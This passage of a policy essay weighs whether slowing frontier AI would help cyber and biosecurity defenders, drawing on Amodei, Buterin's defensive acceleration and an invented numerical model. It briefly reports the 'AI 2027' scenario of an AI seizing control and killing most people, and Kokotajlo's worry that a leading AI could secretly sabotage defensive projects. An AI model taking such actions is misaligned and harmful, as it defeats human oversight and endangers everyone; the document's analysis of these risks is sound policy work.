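Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He argues that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk if researchers spent it on alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as intended. Better alignment would help against AI that attacks on its own initiative, but it would help less against criminals who choose to attack, and it would not get hospitals' software patched. Amodei has a commercial interest in a coordinated slowdown, which could preserve Anthropic's position near the front of the field.

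### Developing protection first

Another approach is to change the order in which technologies arrive. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of other technologies. *Differential technological development* quotes his 2019 version of the idea. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, develop it into a principle for governments and research funders. They would advance three kinds of protective technology:

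- safety technologies, which make a risky technology less harmful, as carbon capture does for a coal plant;
- defensive technologies, such as vaccines;
- substitutes, such as low-emission energy in place of fossil fuels.

Differential technology development requires someone to foresee what a technology will do and to speed up or delay its arrival. Sandbrink and colleagues find that both are sometimes possible. The working-paper version of *Differential technology development* (2022) adds that the approach can still help after a harmful technology has spread widely, as AI that finds software flaws already has.

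Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* discusses Bostrom's conjecture that people will eventually obtain every important capability unless research effectively stops. If that is right, bans mostly delay inventions, and the order in which inventions arrive might matter more because it can change how much harm they do. If vaccines had come before long sea voyages, for example, they could have prevented the epidemics that Europeans brought to the Americas.

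Sandberg also reviews past bans, none of which was completely effective. They tend to work when a technology needs large, expensive and visible equipment, when few people want it, or when one authority decides. They tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply and out of sight, when the incentives are strong, or when many parties are involved. Countries banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, before anyone had used them in battle, but file sharing has survived prosecutions around the world.

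By these criteria, a slowdown in training the most advanced models is possible but difficult. Training needs enormous data centres, which are hard to hide, but many companies and governments want the results. Withdrawing open-weight models that people have already downloaded would be much harder. Restrictions could also hurt defenders. In Sandberg's example of recreational drugs, bans drastically reduced scientific research on the drugs while criminals went on inventing new ones.

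It is hard to delay only the dangerous use of a model that both finds and repairs flaws. But much protective work doesn't require a more capable model. Murphy and Stone suggest that governments invest in technology that lets suppliers patch their customers' systems faster, which would protect weak organisations without waiting for each of them to act. Governments can also fund air filters or replacements for old hospital equipment, whether or not AI progress slows.

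### Defensive acceleration and "AI 2027"

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, calls his version of this idea defensive acceleration, or d/acc. It means speeding up technologies that help people withstand attacks, preferably ones that do not concentrate power. A summary of an interview by Wiblin and Harris (2024), *Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration and how to regulate AI*, describes him as rejecting a slowdown or pause. Bitcoinist reported that by January 2025 he was writing that accelerating the good is not enough. Six months later he supported slowing the development of superintelligent AI, which would be far more capable than people.

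Buterin's *My response to AI 2027* (2025) replies to a widely read scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others. In one of the scenario's endings, an AI that has taken control of the world kills almost everyone in 2030 with biological weapons. Buterin objects that the leading AI in the scenario gains enormous powers while everyone else's defences hardly improve. He argues that if that AI can cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, the second-best AI should be able to install sensors and air filters in buildings.

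Buterin estimates that cleaner air could cut the spread of airborne disease 4-fold, immediate warnings to infected people 3-fold, and stronger immune defences 1.5-fold. Multiplied together, these give an 18-fold reduction. Buterin gives a range of 10 to 20, which he thinks would stop even measles. But a person with measles infects roughly 12 to 18 others where nobody is immune, so only the upper part of his range would be enough. Multiplying the figures also assumes that each measure works as well in combination as it does alone. Even if the measures fell short of stopping an outbreak, an attacker who expected them to limit it would have less reason to try.

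Buterin expects defenders to win eventually in software, because if everyone has excellent bug-finding tools, developers can find the bugs before releasing the code. He accepts that if only an attacker had such a tool, they would find many flaws in the short term. His evidence for the long term includes a falling trend in bug rates from an AI-generated survey, which is weak support for such a strong claim. His argument that developers can find bugs first is better, but it applies more to new code than to the old systems that hospitals and factories run.

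Buterin nevertheless thinks superintelligent AI would be less risky if it arrived in 10 years rather than 3, and less risky still in 30, because society would have more time to prepare. He favours a treaty that regulates the most advanced hardware. He regards actors close to the military as the main source of risk and warns that exempting them could make a slowdown counterproductive. He also wants capable models to spread widely, since defence becomes unrealistic when one party gets very far ahead. He would put more effort into protecting potential victims ("armor the sheep") and less into pursuing attackers.

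Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agrees that there would be more room for defensive technology if advanced AI arrived later, and that a single dominant AI is not the only way forward. But he thinks a six-month lead could be too large for a friendly AI to overcome if progress is very fast. The leading AI could also sabotage defensive projects, or work on all of them except those that would stop it. He adds that going after attackers is sometimes the only practical option, as when societies police murder because they can't give everyone body armour.

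Tom Davidson replied to Kokotajlo that large physical projects take years to build, whether the builder is an AI attempting a takeover or its opponents, so a six-month lead might matter less. Eliezer Yudkowsky doubted that people would build defences in time at all. He asked why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of delusions that other AI had encouraged. He also complained that governments had not stopped gain-of-function research after COVID-19, though the United States has since restricted it.

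### The case against slowing down

Critics of a pause worry that defenders would lose useful tools while attackers carried on. Woodward and Rogoyski cite the NCSC's view that defenders will succeed only if they adopt AI at least as quickly as their adversaries. The two also liken a country that loses access to the best models to a trailing-edge firm.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He also expects AI to be among the best tools against careless or malicious uses of AI. He therefore proposes speed limits on AI that improves itself rather than an end to progress.

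Other countries may not join even a limited slowdown. China called the American proposals a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. The leading companies acknowledge that none of them could coordinate a slowdown alone, according to an article in the national security publication Lawfare. There has been some cooperation, though. Amodei says the White House has set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

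A more cautious objection is that defenders should not count on a slowdown. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that AI has often seemed to stall and then advanced rapidly, so plans that depend on slow progress could fail suddenly. It adds that current models, combined with good tools, already strain existing defences. CyberScoop's opinion article *Why blocking AI models won’t stop the cyber threats they create* (2026) argues that only the government can build the long-term defence America needs. Both arguments support strengthening defences whatever happens to AI progress, but neither shows that a slowdown would make things worse.

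### An invented example

A simple model with invented numbers shows where these positions conflict. Suppose the capability of the best AI models advances 10 units a year. Attackers gain 80% of that progress, or 8 units. Defenders gain half of it, or 5 units, plus 2 units from work that AI progress doesn't speed up, such as replacing old equipment. Defenders therefore gain 7 units a year and lose 1 unit a year relative to attackers.

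If the frontier advances only 5 units a year, defenders gain 2 + 2.5 = 4.5 and attackers gain 4, so defenders gain half a unit a year. In general, the yearly change in the defenders' position is

c + (d − a) × g

where c is calendar-bound work, d and a are the shares of frontier progress that help defenders and attackers, and g is the speed of the frontier. With these numbers, defenders keep up as long as the frontier advances less than about 6.7 units a year. Slowing it by a third would be enough.

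Defenders can respond slowly without falling behind, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out about AI safeguards. If new capabilities arrive every three months and a response takes six, existing safeguards may already cover the next capability, or each response may deal with several. The gap between capability and protection widens only if capability grows faster.

Now suppose attackers need a year to obtain each advance. In the first year of a slowdown, they still gain 8 units from the previous year's fast progress, while defenders gain only 4.5. Relative to attackers, defenders lose 3.5 units that year and then gain half a unit each year after. The table shows how far defenders are ahead of or behind their starting position after slowdowns of different lengths.

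| Years since the start | No slowdown | One-year slowdown | Two-year slowdown | Permanent slowdown | Permanent, but attackers use unrestricted sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −3.5 | −3.5 | −3.5 | −3.5 |
| 2 | −2 | −0.5 | −3 | −3 | −7 |
| 3 | −3 | −1.5 | 0 | −2.5 | −10.5 |
| 4 | −4 | −2.5 | −1 | −2 | −14 |

A permanent slowdown leaves defenders better off than no slowdown only after 2 years and 8 months. A one-year slowdown does so about a year earlier, because defenders benefit from faster progress as soon as it ends, while attackers are held back for another year. If a slowdown lasts T years, and T is at least one, defenders are 1.5 × T units better off a year after it ends.

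Defenders get this gain only if nothing irreversible happens during the dip. A company can repair its network after a break-in, but it can't make stolen medical records secret again. The gain also disappears if the frontier jumps to where it would have been without the slowdown, for example because companies kept buying chips and preparing larger models. Attackers would reach the same capability a year later, and defenders would be no better prepared than they would have been anyway.

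In the last column, attackers use models that the slowdown does not cover, so they keep gaining 8 units a year and defenders lose 3.5 every year. Projecting this loss over several years could overstate the harm. If the unrestricted models start a year behind, they overtake the restricted frontier after two years, and defenders who are allowed to switch would then regain their old speed. By then, they would be 5 units worse off than without a slowdown.

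### At the same date or the same capability?

The answer can also depend on when one compares the two paths. Suppose now that defenders gain 80% of frontier progress, while attackers gain 50% and have no lag. Calendar-bound work still adds 2 units a year.

| | Full speed | Half speed |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders' gain on attackers after one year | 5 | 3.5 |
| Defenders' gain on attackers once the frontier has advanced 10 units | 5 | 7 |

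After one year, the slowdown has left defenders worse off. But at half speed the frontier takes two years to advance 10 units instead of one, so by then defenders have done twice as much calendar-bound work and are better off than they would have been after the same advance at full speed. An immediate slowdown improves defenders' position on a given date only if attackers get the larger share of frontier progress, but it always means more calendar-bound work is done by the time AI reaches a given capability.

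Whether to compare defences at the same date or at the same level of AI capability depends on the danger. For ransomware, which does damage every week, the same-date comparison matters because each year of weak defence means more victims. For a model that could help someone start a pandemic, the number of buildings with clean air when that model arrives matters more. People thinking of different dangers could therefore disagree about the same slowdown even if they accept the same numbers.

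In the second comparison, more calendar-bound work does not guarantee a better overall balance, because slower progress also narrows the gap between the frontier and an attacker who lags behind it. An attacker who is a year behind trails by 10 units at full speed but by only 5 at half speed. In the original example, defenders lose 4 units once from this narrower gap, and the additional calendar-bound work makes up for the loss only after the frontier has advanced 20 units.

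*“Slower tech development” can be about ordering, gradualness, or distance from now* distinguishes three further reasons for delay. The first is to have a particular protection arrive before the technology that makes it necessary, such as reliable DNA screening before cheap desktop DNA printers, an example from a commenter. The second is to progress in smaller steps, which give more warnings and more time to study models that resemble the dangerous ones. The third is to allow more years for laws and habits to change. A slowdown that ends in a sudden jump would provide some of the extra years but not the smaller steps.

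### What each position assumes

The positions differ from the example in different places.

| Position | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| PauseAI | Attackers get the larger share of frontier progress, and a halt would hold them back too |
| Sandbrink and colleagues | Governments can raise the 2 units of work that does not depend on the frontier |
| Buterin | Defenders' share eventually exceeds attackers' if models spread widely, but physical defences need time |
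| Kokotajlo | The attacker may be the leading AI itself, with no lag and the power to sabotage defences |
| Amodei | Developers can slow down together and would use the time to make models safer |
| Critics of a pause | Attackers would keep advancing with unrestricted models |

Buterin's optimism about software is compatible with his support for delay. Suppose defenders start to benefit more than attackers once the frontier has advanced 20 units. At full speed, defenders reach that point after two years and are 2 units worse off than at the start. At half speed, they take four years but end up 2 units better off if attackers have no lag. If attackers have a one-year lag, defenders still take four years but end up 2 units worse off, the same as at full speed. A slowdown could therefore prolong the dangerous period without improving the defenders' position at the end of it.

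Slower progress also helps in Kokotajlo's scenario, because a six-month lead amounts to 5 units at full speed but only 2.5 at half speed. But if the leading AI controlled all work on defence, extra time wouldn't help unless people noticed that the AI was sabotaging it.

### Evidence for the assumptions

Delays in developing vaccines and installing patches are good evidence that much defensive work is limited by calendar time. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) warns that faster AI research may not speed up human and institutional responses. The share of defensive work limited in this way probably varies by field. The Lawfare article suggests that a few weeks' lead might have been enough for software makers to deal with Claude Mythos Preview, while biological defences take much longer. That seems too optimistic about software, since many of Microsoft's fixes came months after the company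 got the model.

It is less certain that defenders would use extra time well. Trailing-edge firms tend to spend more only after an attack, so a quiet period could lead them to do less. In the example without a lag, a slowdown stops helping if it reduces calendar-bound work from 2 units a year to 0.5. The "evidence dilemma" that Bengio and colleagues describe makes this loss of urgency hard to prevent, because governments that act early may lock in ineffective measures, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* favours preparing now, while acknowledging uncertainty about how much automated research will speed up AI and how dangerous that would be.

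There is moderately strong evidence that attackers benefit more from frontier AI progress than weak organisations do. Murphy and Stone expect inertia, old code and reliance on people to limit what these organisations gain from AI. Lohn also lists bureaucracy and the need for reliability among defenders' disadvantages. In March 2026 three security leaders, Kevin Mandia, Morgan Adamski and Alex Stamos, said that AI was finding bugs faster than anyone could fix them. They expected the next two years to favour attackers (Otto, 2026, *Security leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'*). This is expert opinion, and people in the security industry have an interest in alarming their customers, but the patching backlogs support their view.

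Murphy and Stone consider the net effect unclear for the best-resourced defenders. A software maker that can test repairs automatically may gain as much from AI as attackers do, in which case slowing the frontier would not leave it better off on any given date. Safeguards inside AI models may improve more slowly than the models themselves. One reason, *Measuring AI R&D Automation* suggests, is that safety is harder to measure than capability, which makes it harder for AI to speed up safety research. Nobody has measured any of these shares in a common unit, so the 50% and 80% in the example remain guesses.

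The attacker lag is easier to estimate. Open-weight models have recently trailed closed ones by four to seven months on hacking tasks. If the example used those lags instead of a year, a permanent slowdown would become better for defenders than no slowdown after about 11 to 19 months. A slowdown would affect attackers sooner if they can misuse the newest closed models, because their lag is shorter, and later if they rely on other people to package tools.

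The most doubtful assumption in that calculation is that open-weight developers slow down too. Most of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, and China's response to the American proposals gives little reason to expect them to join soon. If attackers' gains from unrestricted models continued at the old speed, the slowdown in the example would help defenders in the long run only if those models' share of attackers' gains were below 37.5%. Defenders would gain ground on attackers only if the share were below 12.5%. The true share is unknown, and it would probably grow as unrestricted models improved. But it could shrink if their developers depend on copying the leading companies, because slower progress at those companies would leave less to copy.
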